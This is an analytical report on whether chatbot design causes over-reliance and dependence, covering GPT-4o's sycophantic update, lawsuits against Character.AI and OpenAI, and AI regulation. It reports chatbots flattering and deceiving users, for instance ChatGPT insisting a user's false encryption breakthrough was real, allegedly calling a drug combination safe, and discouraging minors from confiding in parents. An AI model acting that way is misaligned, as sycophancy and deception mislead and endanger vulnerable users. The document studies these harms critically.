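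OpenAI probably did not intend the flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour went against the company's published guidelines for its models. The update would still count as engineered reliance if it increased over-reliance.

The episode is strong evidence that changes in training made the chatbot more sycophantic, but OpenAI's accounts contain no figures on whether users accepted more wrong answers or became more attached. Users' memories can't replace those figures. One person quoted by Noshin and colleagues remembered the April version as objective and versions after May as too agreeable, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's account.

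### Why a sudden change is stronger evidence

When a company changes a chatbot for everyone within a day or two, its users' personalities, habits and trust in computers stay nearly the same. If they suddenly start accepting more wrong answers, those traits are unlikely to be the reason. But such traits could explain a correlation between heavy use and dependence, because heavy and light users may have differed from the start.

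A rollback provides another test of whether an update caused over-reliance. If over-reliance rises with the update and falls when the company removes it, an unrelated cause could explain both changes only if it appeared and disappeared at the same times.

Other events can still interfere, such as news coverage that makes people more suspicious of chatbots. An evaluator can allow for this by following users of a chatbot that did not change:

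> Estimated design effect = change among users of the updated chatbot − change among users of the unchanged chatbot

Suppose acceptance of wrong answers rises from 30% to 40% among users of the updated chatbot, and from 31% to 33% among users of the unchanged one. The estimated effect is 10 − 2, or 8 percentage points. This assumes both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. The evaluator also has to include people who stopped using the product, because if the most sceptical users left, the average acceptance rate would rise even if nobody became more reliant.

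Gradual changes are much harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase continued over several months, and the new models alone should have caused an immediate jump.

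A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because rates also rose within those topics. But users may have become more willing to reveal personal problems, or different people may have started rating conversations. The researchers therefore did not attribute the rise to the new models.

The length of time people used a model also limits what a sudden change to it can reveal. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days, long enough to influence some decisions but probably too short to create lasting dependence. The later withdrawal of GPT-4o affected people who had used it for much longer.

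### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model from most users' menus. Some users protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying users. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Lawsuits against OpenAI also involve the model.

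In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for practical tasks. These figures describe a small and vocal group, since the posts came from only 381 accounts.

The protesters could still use ChatGPT with a newer model, so a general tendency to trust or bond with machines does not fully explain their reaction. Something about GPT-4o, or their history with it, mattered to them. Wu notes that OpenAI itself listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

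But people can miss a product without having been unhealthily dependent on it. Many protesters objected to losing the choice of model, and Lai concludes that this helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. In a larger study of 61,846 posts up to March 2026, Wu found that people also questioned whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who had cried all morning over the lost "friend" and another who complained that the new model reasoned badly.

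Users may also be wrong about what they miss. Many called GPT-4o's successors "cold" or "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims by comparing generations of GPT models and concluded that empathy had not changed. If that is right, people were reacting to some other difference, or to losing GPT-4o itself.

For people who are already attached, a safer design can be painful at first. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejection and grief, then stopped using it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, one ChatGPT user compares the switch to GPT-5 with "an unwanted breakup". An evaluator who measured distress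 only in the week after such a change could conclude that the safer design was more harmful.

Data about GPT-4o also reflect how OpenAI offered it. GPT-4o was the default for 451 days, so many people used it without choosing it. This could explain why 81% of the chats Moore and colleagues collected were with GPT-4o, even if it was no riskier than other models. After August 2025, people had to pay for it and select it, so its remaining users were probably more attached than average, whatever effect the model had on them.

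Later records may not identify the model correctly. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had selected. An evaluator who relied on the user's selection could attribute another model's replies to GPT-4o. This error would be most likely in the emotional conversations that matter most for studying dependence.

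## Enforcement cases, lawsuits and statutes

Outside researchers rarely see how a company tested a design or what its staff thought of the results. Courts and regulators can demand internal records of both, so legal cases sometimes produce evidence about design that conversation logs lack. But most cases end before a judge or jury weighs that evidence. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a company that settles usually does not admit wrongdoing. A ruling or verdict is a finding, though it may concern a narrow legal point.

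### Dark patterns at Epic Games and Amazon

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, pursued dark patterns in games and shopping before it turned to chatbots. It can act against deceptive practices, which are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Neither test requires the agency to prove that the company intended harm.

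In December 2022, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds to settle FTC allegations that a confusing button layout led players to buy items by accident, for example while waking the game from sleep mode. The agency also alleged that Epic ignored more than a million complaints and used internal tests to make its cancel and refund options harder to find. No court examined those tests because of the settlement, but they would be unusually good evidence of a design effect, since the company would have compared versions and kept the one that worked against its customers.

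The FTC's 2023 case against Amazon went further. The agency alleged that Amazon enrolled people in its Prime subscription without clear consent and made them click through several pages to cancel. It also alleged that managers had delayed or rejected a simpler cancellation process because it would reduce revenue. The FTC quoted internal messages in which staff called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world".

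In September 2025, shortly before the trial, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The ruling concerned the order of the screens, so the judge did not have to decide how many people would have subscribed anyway. Days into the trial, Amazon settled the rest of the case for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

Internal documents mattered in both cases because they can show what a company knew, which affects penalties. They matter less for causation, because employees may wrongly believe that a design misleads people or fail to notice when one does.

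Unwanted purchases are also easier to identify than over-reliance. A customer can say they never meant to subscribe, and a bank statement shows the loss, whereas someone who becomes attached to a chatbot may have chosen to have every conversation.

### How courts judge design and causation

Suppose the man with flu had a bad reaction to the antibiotics and sued the chatbot's developer. He might argue that the product had a design defect, a danger that comes from how the company planned the product and so exists in every copy.

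American courts mainly use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its usefulness. Plaintiffs often support their claim with a reasonable alternative design, a practical version that would have reduced the danger while keeping the product useful. Some states require this evidence, but in Florida it is optional.

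The developer might reply that the man misused the chatbot by treating it as a doctor. This defence is weaker if the developer could have foreseen the misuse. A chair manufacturer has to allow for people standing on its chairs, and chatbot developers know that people ask chatbots about their health.

Even if he wins on those points, a court may find him partly to blame because he could have read the leaflet or called a pharmacist. It could then reduce his compensation under the rule of comparative fault. In most negligence cases in Florida, a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault recovers nothing, while California courts only reduce the award. As the earlier example of flattery and trust showed, no experiment can divide jointly caused mistakes into correct shares. A jury sets its percentages by judging how each side should have behaved, so they do not measure how much automation bias contributed.

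The man would also have to prove causation. Civil courts generally ask whether the harm would have occurred without the defect, and whether the defect and the harm are linked closely enough to justify liability. The plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not. If the only evidence is statistical, the design has to more than double the rate of harm, so that the attributable fraction exceeds 50%. Only some of the results described earlier would pass this test.

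| Design and outcome | Rate with the design | Rate with the comparison | Share due to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive dark patterns, accepting a data protection plan | 42% | 11% | 74% |
| Mild dark patterns, accepting the same plan | 26% | 11% | 58% |
| Warm chatbot, agreeing with a wrong answer | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| Relationship-seeking chatbot, signs of dependency | 25% | 21% | 16% |

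Based on these figures, someone who accepted the plan after seeing the dark patterns could argue that the design was probably responsible. A user of the warm or relationship-seeking chatbot would need more evidence, such as messages showing that they had doubts until the chatbot dismissed those doubts. Courts differ in how much weight they give a doubling of risk.

A design can harm many people even if hardly any of them could prove it. If a warm chatbot leads users to make 18 extra mistakes for every 100 wrong answers it gives, the total may be very large, but nobody can tell which users made the extra ones. Regulators are often better placed than individual users to bring such a case because they can act on behalf of the public.

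### The suits against Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the company's chatbots fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with the boy, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

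Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case continue. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas or expressions in it.

That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because it results from how a company trains and instructs a model, but users encounter it only as words. The ruling did not establish that any feature harmed Garcia's son, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

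Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, on undisclosed terms. The settlements leave open whether the app's design caused the deaths and injuries. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected attempts by chatbot companies to use Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Rejecting that defence allows a case to proceed without deciding whether the chatbot caused the harm.

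The company had already changed its product. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that it stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 in 2025 and called the changes "extraordinary steps". The decision shows that a more restricted version was feasible, but it isn't an admission that the earlier version caused harm. Courts often refuse to treat later safety improvements as proof of a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

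Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and the District of Columbia, asked for protections in any sale of the company or its data. They also warned that the restrictions on minors were voluntary, so a buyer could remove them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog report, points out that the states' filing was a notice reserving the right to object later, not a lawsuit or formal objection. In it, the states claimed that the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment despite knowing of serious safety risks. The Illinois Attorney General describes the results of the states' investigation as "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

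By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing Character.AI's plan to auction its users' chats, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The planned sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. It also included risk scores that the company had assigned to users it had flagged. The scores suggest that Character.AI tried to identify people who might come to harm. Linking any harm to the product's design would still require comparing those users with similar people who used a different product.

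### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) covers subjects ranging from children's privacy to mass shootings and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Four of the design features it describes could increase reliance or dependence.

| Feature | What Florida alleges | Support offered |
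|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Draws users deeper into conversation by affirming whatever they believe | A newspaper's analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no |
| Memory | Simulates a personal connection | OpenAI turned the feature on by default and advertised it as making ChatGPT more helpful |
| Human-like persona | Leads users to trust ChatGPT and confide in it | ChatGPT uses first-person pronouns and emotional language |
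| Suggestions for continuing | Prolong use, which brings OpenAI data and subscriptions | The experience of Allan Brooks, a user who bought a subscription during a long delusion |

Brooks's story is the most detailed evidence of over-reliance in the complaint. ChatGPT persuaded Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough that could defeat modern encryption. He repeatedly asked whether the breakthrough was real or role play, and ChatGPT insisted it was real. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the conversations found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

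Brooks did try to check, so a simple failure to question the computer does not explain his mistake. But he asked the same chatbot that had misled him, and a user who trusted it less might have asked a mathematician. The percentages describe one user's conversations, with no version of ChatGPT that flattered him less for comparison. The ratio of yes to no in the larger sample has a similar weakness, because people may ask many questions to which "yes" is the right answer.

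Florida also cites research that does not isolate the effect of ChatGPT's design. The trial by Fang and colleagues linked heavy use to loneliness, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. Another study found that students reasoned less well with ChatGPT than with a search engine, but the two products differ in many ways.

In a passage about ChatGPT's "purposeful design that creates growing reliance", the state cites a study of physicians using language models that has "Automation Bias" in its title. Purposeful design and automation bias can both contribute to reliance, since a design can take advantage of the bias. But finding the bias among users does not show that the design made it worse.

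Florida links several tragedies to GPT-4o and to OpenAI's admission that an update had made the model too agreeable. One is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had long conversations with ChatGPT. But Raine had died by mid-April 2025, before OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April. The admission therefore doesn't establish that the version he used was too agreeable, though it may have been.

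Some of the harms in the complaint come from the chatbot's help rather than from over-reliance, as when a person who already intends to commit a crime asks for information and receives it. The case of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, is a much better example of over-reliance. According to the complaint, he died in 2025 after ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine two drugs. If that is accurate, he relied on a dangerously wrong answer, and a version of ChatGPT that warned him would be an obvious comparison.

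In its product liability claim, Florida uses both tests of defect and proposes alternative designs. It argues that OpenAI could have made a chatbot "without the harm-causing features", or could have done more safety testing and kept its safety teams. Florida doesn't specify what would replace those features. Its second proposal concerns how the company works, and although more testing might have led to a safer chatbot, testing is not a design to compare with ChatGPT.

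The Florida Attorney General quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and alleges that OpenAI's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT could be wrong. If people trust ChatGPT because of such claims, OpenAI caused part of what looks like automation bias. An experimenter could test this by showing the advertisements to only some users before giving all of them the same wrong answers.

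### Misuse and existing vulnerability

OpenAI's reply to a separate lawsuit by Raine's parents shows how a chatbot company may shift attention to the user. In November 2025, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had misused the product. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

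The misuse argument depends partly on what OpenAI could foresee. Florida cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI for companionship at least once, so a company has good reason to expect teenagers to confide in chatbots. An unenforced rule in the terms of service also does little to prevent this.

The repeated advice to seek help is evidence in OpenAI's favor that it had built in some protection. But the advice also shows that ChatGPT could respond safely, so a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have done so every time.

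The argument that the user was already vulnerable is the closest legal equivalent to blaming automation bias, because it attributes the outcome to a trait of the user. If a person would have been harmed in the same way with any chatbot, or with none, the design did not cause the harm. But a vulnerability can also make a design more dangerous. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's website experiment, dark patterns had a stronger effect on less educated people, accounting for about 60% of acceptances in that group and 19% among graduates. The less educated group would therefore have the stronger case that the design caused the outcome.

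American courts also follow the "eggshell skull" rule, under which a defendant who wrongfully injures an unusually fragile person is responsible for the full injury. The rule affects how much the defendant owes, but the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant's conduct caused the injury. This is especially difficult in suicide cases because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with some exceptions.

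California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents companies from avoiding responsibility by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), their central claim about design is that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged minors from telling their parents what they had told it.

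Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* describes the states' theory that an agreeable chatbot earns a user's confidence, which gives its answers more influence when the user is vulnerable. Because the theory claims an interaction between agreeableness and vulnerability, an evaluator would need to test it by comparing agreeable and less agreeable versions among both vulnerable users and others. The article stresses that the courts have not yet established any of the allegations.

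OpenAI responded that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for young users, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate that version. However, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

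The states rely heavily on consumer protection laws. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska, for example, invokes its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act and two laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. These laws may let a state win without proving that a particular design choice harmed a particular user. Florida's law defines a deceptive act as one that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A court could therefore find that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety without deciding whether its agreeable manner made them rely on it more.

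The cases may also end in settlements, which can change a product quickly but leave the question of causation unanswered unless the company also releases its data. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Fortune reports that Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures.

### The FTC's inquiry and Italy's fine

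The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children, approve characters and make money from engagement. The agency used its power to study an industry, so it did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and the inquiry is not itself evidence that chatbots cause dependence. The companies' replies could include evidence that most outside research lacks, such as internal comparisons of different designs.

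Writers on AI companions often mention the €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed in 2025 on Luka, the company behind Replika. The authority found that Luka had processed personal data without a proper legal basis, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no effective way to check users' ages. These violations did not depend on how warmly the chatbot spoke to users. The authority had expressed concern about children and emotionally fragile people when it first restricted Replika in 2023, but it did not base the fine on emotional dependence.

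### Manipulation and automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation and automation bias in separate articles. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only when several conditions are met:

- The technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision.
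- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator does not have to prove that the company intended to cause harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances, if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

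The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. This is a lower standard than the statistical proof described above, and the harm need not have happened yet. However, under the preamble to the Act, an intention to distort behaviour should not be assumed when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. A user's unusual personal history might be one such factor. A common habit such as deferring to computers would be hard to call unforeseeable, since the Act mentions it by name.

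Article 5 would be hard to apply to the man with flu, because the ban covers only decisions a person would not otherwise have made. The chatbot's agreement might count as deceptive, but he already wanted to take the antibiotics and may have taken them anyway. Much of the harm from sycophancy may fall outside the ban for the same reason, since sycophancy often strengthens a decision the user has nearly reached.

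Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them and remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. Most everyday chatbot conversations fall outside this rule because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

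Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act does not adequately address design and the working environment as causes of automation bias. They also question whether it should require awareness instead of regulating the risk directly. The company has to make awareness possible, but the overseer still has to resist the bias. An overseer who approves a wrong recommendation is then easy to blame, even when the interface made disagreement slow or the employer allowed only seconds for each decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should draw on current research into how people work with AI.

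The experiments described earlier support their concern. Teaching students about automation bias reduced one kind of error in Skitka's simulator but not the other, and briefing people about dark patterns before a conversation did not significantly reduce their compliance. A legal duty to make overseers aware of the problem could have similarly limited results. But Article 14 covers the system's design as well as its users, so regulators could read it more broadly and ask companies to show that people catch errors when using their interface.

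The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may help individuals more. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it recognises medically confirmed psychological harm. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to an injury excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely, and the company can then try to disprove it. This would make it easier to win a case about a chatbot, but a presumption of causation determines who has to produce evidence and should not be mistaken for a measured effect of the chatbot's design.

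### Rules for companion chatbots in California and China

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

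These duties are easy to check because a regulator only has to see whether the notice appears, but that check doesn't show whether they reduce dependence. The label experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that reminding users that the chatbot is a machine may not protect them from its flattery. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill. The final law lets a company make its chatbot warm and agreeable, as long as the company follows the other rules.

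China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed more direct limits on design in December 2025. Its draft rules for human-like AI services would forbid companies from designing them to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Users would receive a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and companies could not obstruct people who wanted to leave an emotional companionship service. That last rule would cover a tactic De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, which is making users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

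A ban on design goals depends on intent, so it could miss a chatbot that becomes addictive because its developer trained it on users' ratings. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring companies to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. Companies would need a reliable measure of dependence, which researchers do not yet have, and would have to monitor intimate conversations closely. The planned auction of Character.AI's chats shows that such records can be put up for sale when a company fails.

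## Criteria for attributing over-reliance to design

An evaluator has to separate three questions: what caused the over-reliance, who deserves blame for it, and who is legally liable. An experiment can show that a chatbot's design made people accept more wrong answers, but this doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong. A court can also order a company to pay without determining how much over-reliance its design caused.

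### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

A design is causally responsible for over-reliance to the extent that people would have over-relied less with a feasible alternative. This difference, called the design effect, does not depend on the company's intentions. Legal responsibility depends on the jurisdiction's statutes and doctrines, so a company could be liable for the same chatbot in one state but not in another.

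In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that moral responsibility requires more than causation, and that the company must also have been able to foresee the harm and take steps to prevent it. They compare chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men, but Goethe could not rewrite the copies he had sold or see how each reader was taking the story. Game developers can watch how people play and release updates. Chatbot companies can monitor individual conversations and change the chatbot at any time. Replika's developer, for example, cut back its chatbots' erotic role play after they had sexually harassed users.

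Voinea and colleagues argue that companies can foresee general kinds of harm from chatbots, such as users becoming attached. They accept that no company can predict each conversation and that users help create them, which might seem to make users partly to blame. Their argument is convincing for harms that researchers have already documented, but less so for factual over-reliance, because companies can rarely tell from conversation logs whether someone accepted a wrong answer. Voinea and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring software often misreads sarcasm and context.

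An evaluator has to establish whether using the chatbot caused the harm before judging how much blame the company deserves. A company that discovers an unforeseeable effect of a feature and removes the feature within days has caused some harm but may deserve little blame. If it leaves the feature in place for another year, it deserves much more blame, even though the design effect is the same size.

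### Use error and abnormal use

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem when, for example, a nurse enters the wrong dose on a confusing pump. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls this a "use error". The user does something the manufacturer did not expect, or fails to do something the manufacturer expected, and gets a result the user did not expect. The error must be able to cause harm and must not come from device failure alone. The definition does not assign fault, and the guidance recommends that manufacturers prevent such errors through design as far as possible.

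The main standard on the subject, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical devices* (2020), treats use errors as part of normal use. It defines abnormal use as deliberate conduct, such as sabotage or reckless use, that violates normal use and is beyond any further reasonable control through interface design. The FDA adopted almost the same definition when it revised its guidance in August 2026, according to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy.

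These rules do not cover most general-purpose chatbots, but the distinction between use error and abnormal use applies well to them. The man with flu made a use error, because he wanted good advice and thought he had got it. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a quack doctor and then follows its advice for a dare is closer to abnormal use. The FDA's list of hazards also includes uses that a manufacturer anticipated and could have made safer but didn't, such as bad habits. Deferring to a computer is one such habit.

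The man's carelessness does not cancel the design's effect. He could have called a pharmacist, but if he would have been just as careless with a plainer chatbot and come to no harm, the design made the difference. Careful people also make these mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones.

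### The moral crumple zone

Evaluators can also blame users for things those users could hardly control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the system, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information from a control room that other people had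 designed.

A chatbot company can create a moral crumple zone with one line of small print telling users to check important information. However, most chatbot users have more control than those operators did. The man with flu had no alarms going off and could have taken an hour to read the leaflet. How much blame he deserves depends on whether he could realistically have discovered the mistake and had any reason to look for one.

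### Seven criteria

The criteria in the next table are a synthesis of the research and legal cases discussed so far, and no regulator or court has adopted them. The first four concern cause and harm, and the last three help decide whether the company deserves blame.

| Criterion | Evidence that meets it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There is an identifiable feature | An instruction, training reward or screen element that the company can change | Changing it may change something else, as when steering a chatbot to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic |
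| 2. People over-rely more than with a feasible comparison design | An experiment that randomly assigns similar users to the two versions | An extreme comparison, such as a chatbot told to condemn the user, can exaggerate the effect |
| 3. Over-reliance changes with the feature's strength | Results for several strengths, or for an update and its rollback | The effect may peak in the middle, as attachment did in the trial of relationship-seeking |
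| 4. The added reliance harms users' accuracy or interests | More wrong answers accepted with no matching gain on right ones, or attachment without benefit | Short tests miss slow harms, and averages hide harm to a few people |
| 5. The company knew of the effect, tested for it, profited from it or could have foreseen it | Internal tests, staff warnings, or published research on similar features | Harms look more predictable in hindsight, and a profitable feature may be harmless |
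| 6. An alternative keeps most of the benefit | A version that users find about as helpful, with less over-reliance | Users may like it in a short test and abandon it later |
| 7. Users have no effective control or warning | Tests in which warnings and settings leave behaviour unchanged | A warning can look useless if the people in the test already distrusted the chatbot |

Every design influences people, so the second criterion is whether users do worse with a given design than they would have with an alternative the company could have offered.

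The third criterion needs some flexibility because not every design feature varies in strength. A "Keep chatting" button is either there or not, so an evaluator can only remove it and put it back. When a feature can vary, a steady rise in over-reliance as it gets stronger makes it less likely that an accidental difference between two versions explains the result.

The fifth criterion includes harms the company could have foreseen, since a company could otherwise protect itself by never testing. Profit is the weakest evidence on the list because companies also profit from features that help people, and a feature that loses money can still mislead users.

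### When a feature helps and harms

A design feature can improve some decisions and worsen others. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model's answers included citations, and the physicians rated whether each citation supported the answer.

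| Situation | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, model was right: physician switched | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right, model was wrong: physician did not switch | 92% | 35% |

If the citations caused these differences, then for every 100 cases they corrected 43 more mistakes in the first row and caused 57 more in the second. They would then reduce mistakes overall if first-row cases were at least a third more common than second-row cases. This is likely with an accurate model, so an evaluator who counted only the wrong answers that physicians accepted could condemn a feature that did more good than harm. However, physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to say that a citation supported it, in which case the citation did not cause the difference.

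Yazan and colleagues note that under-reliance can be as harmful as over-reliance. The fourth criterion must therefore include both kinds of mistake, and give more weight to one if it is worse. For example, taking a useless antibiotic and ignoring good advice to see a doctor are both errors, but their consequences can be very different.

Adults may also prefer a warm chatbot and accept that it will mislead them a little more often. That choice deserves respect if it is informed, but participants in the experiments on warmth and sycophancy mostly did not notice the effect. A company could tell users how often people accept wrong answers from each version and let them pick. If most still picked the warm one, the over-reliance would still be due to the design, but the company would deserve less blame.

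Users may not have to make this choice, because a company can often keep a chatbot's sympathy and remove only its agreement with users' mistakes. The lack of a workable alternative does not automatically clear the company. Voinea and colleagues argue that when grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them, the responsible course may be to restrict or withdraw the chatbot.

### Whether explanations and warnings protect users

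A company might say that users are in control because the chatbot explains its answers. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people reject bad advice. In the study, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, both before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers had tampered with the data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the recommendation.

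The researchers found that the AI's apparent transparency had opposing effects. People who thought they understood its reasoning were less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, once the analysis accounted for their other views of the AI. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both views went with more wrong switches. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect link, the figures were:

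> Total effect of transparency on wrong switches = −0.26 (direct) + 0.21 (through trust) + 0.22 (through responsibility) = 0.17

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can cause over-reliance, but their evidence is weaker than it appears. Explanations only slightly increased how transparent the AI seemed (0.19), and the resulting effect on switching to wrong answers was only about 0.03 (0.19 × 0.17). The simple correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was 0.105, which implies about 0.3 extra wrong switches per person over the 12 cars. A difference that small could be due to chance. Participants also rated the AI's competence and responsibility after the task, so some may have called it competent because they had followed it.

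The study is therefore better evidence that explanations failed to protect people than that they harmed them, but that failure is enough to meet the seventh criterion.

The kind of explanation a system gives also affects over-reliance. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them. Half the answers were wrong. The study had five versions, with 25 people using each, and the table shows four of them.

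| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
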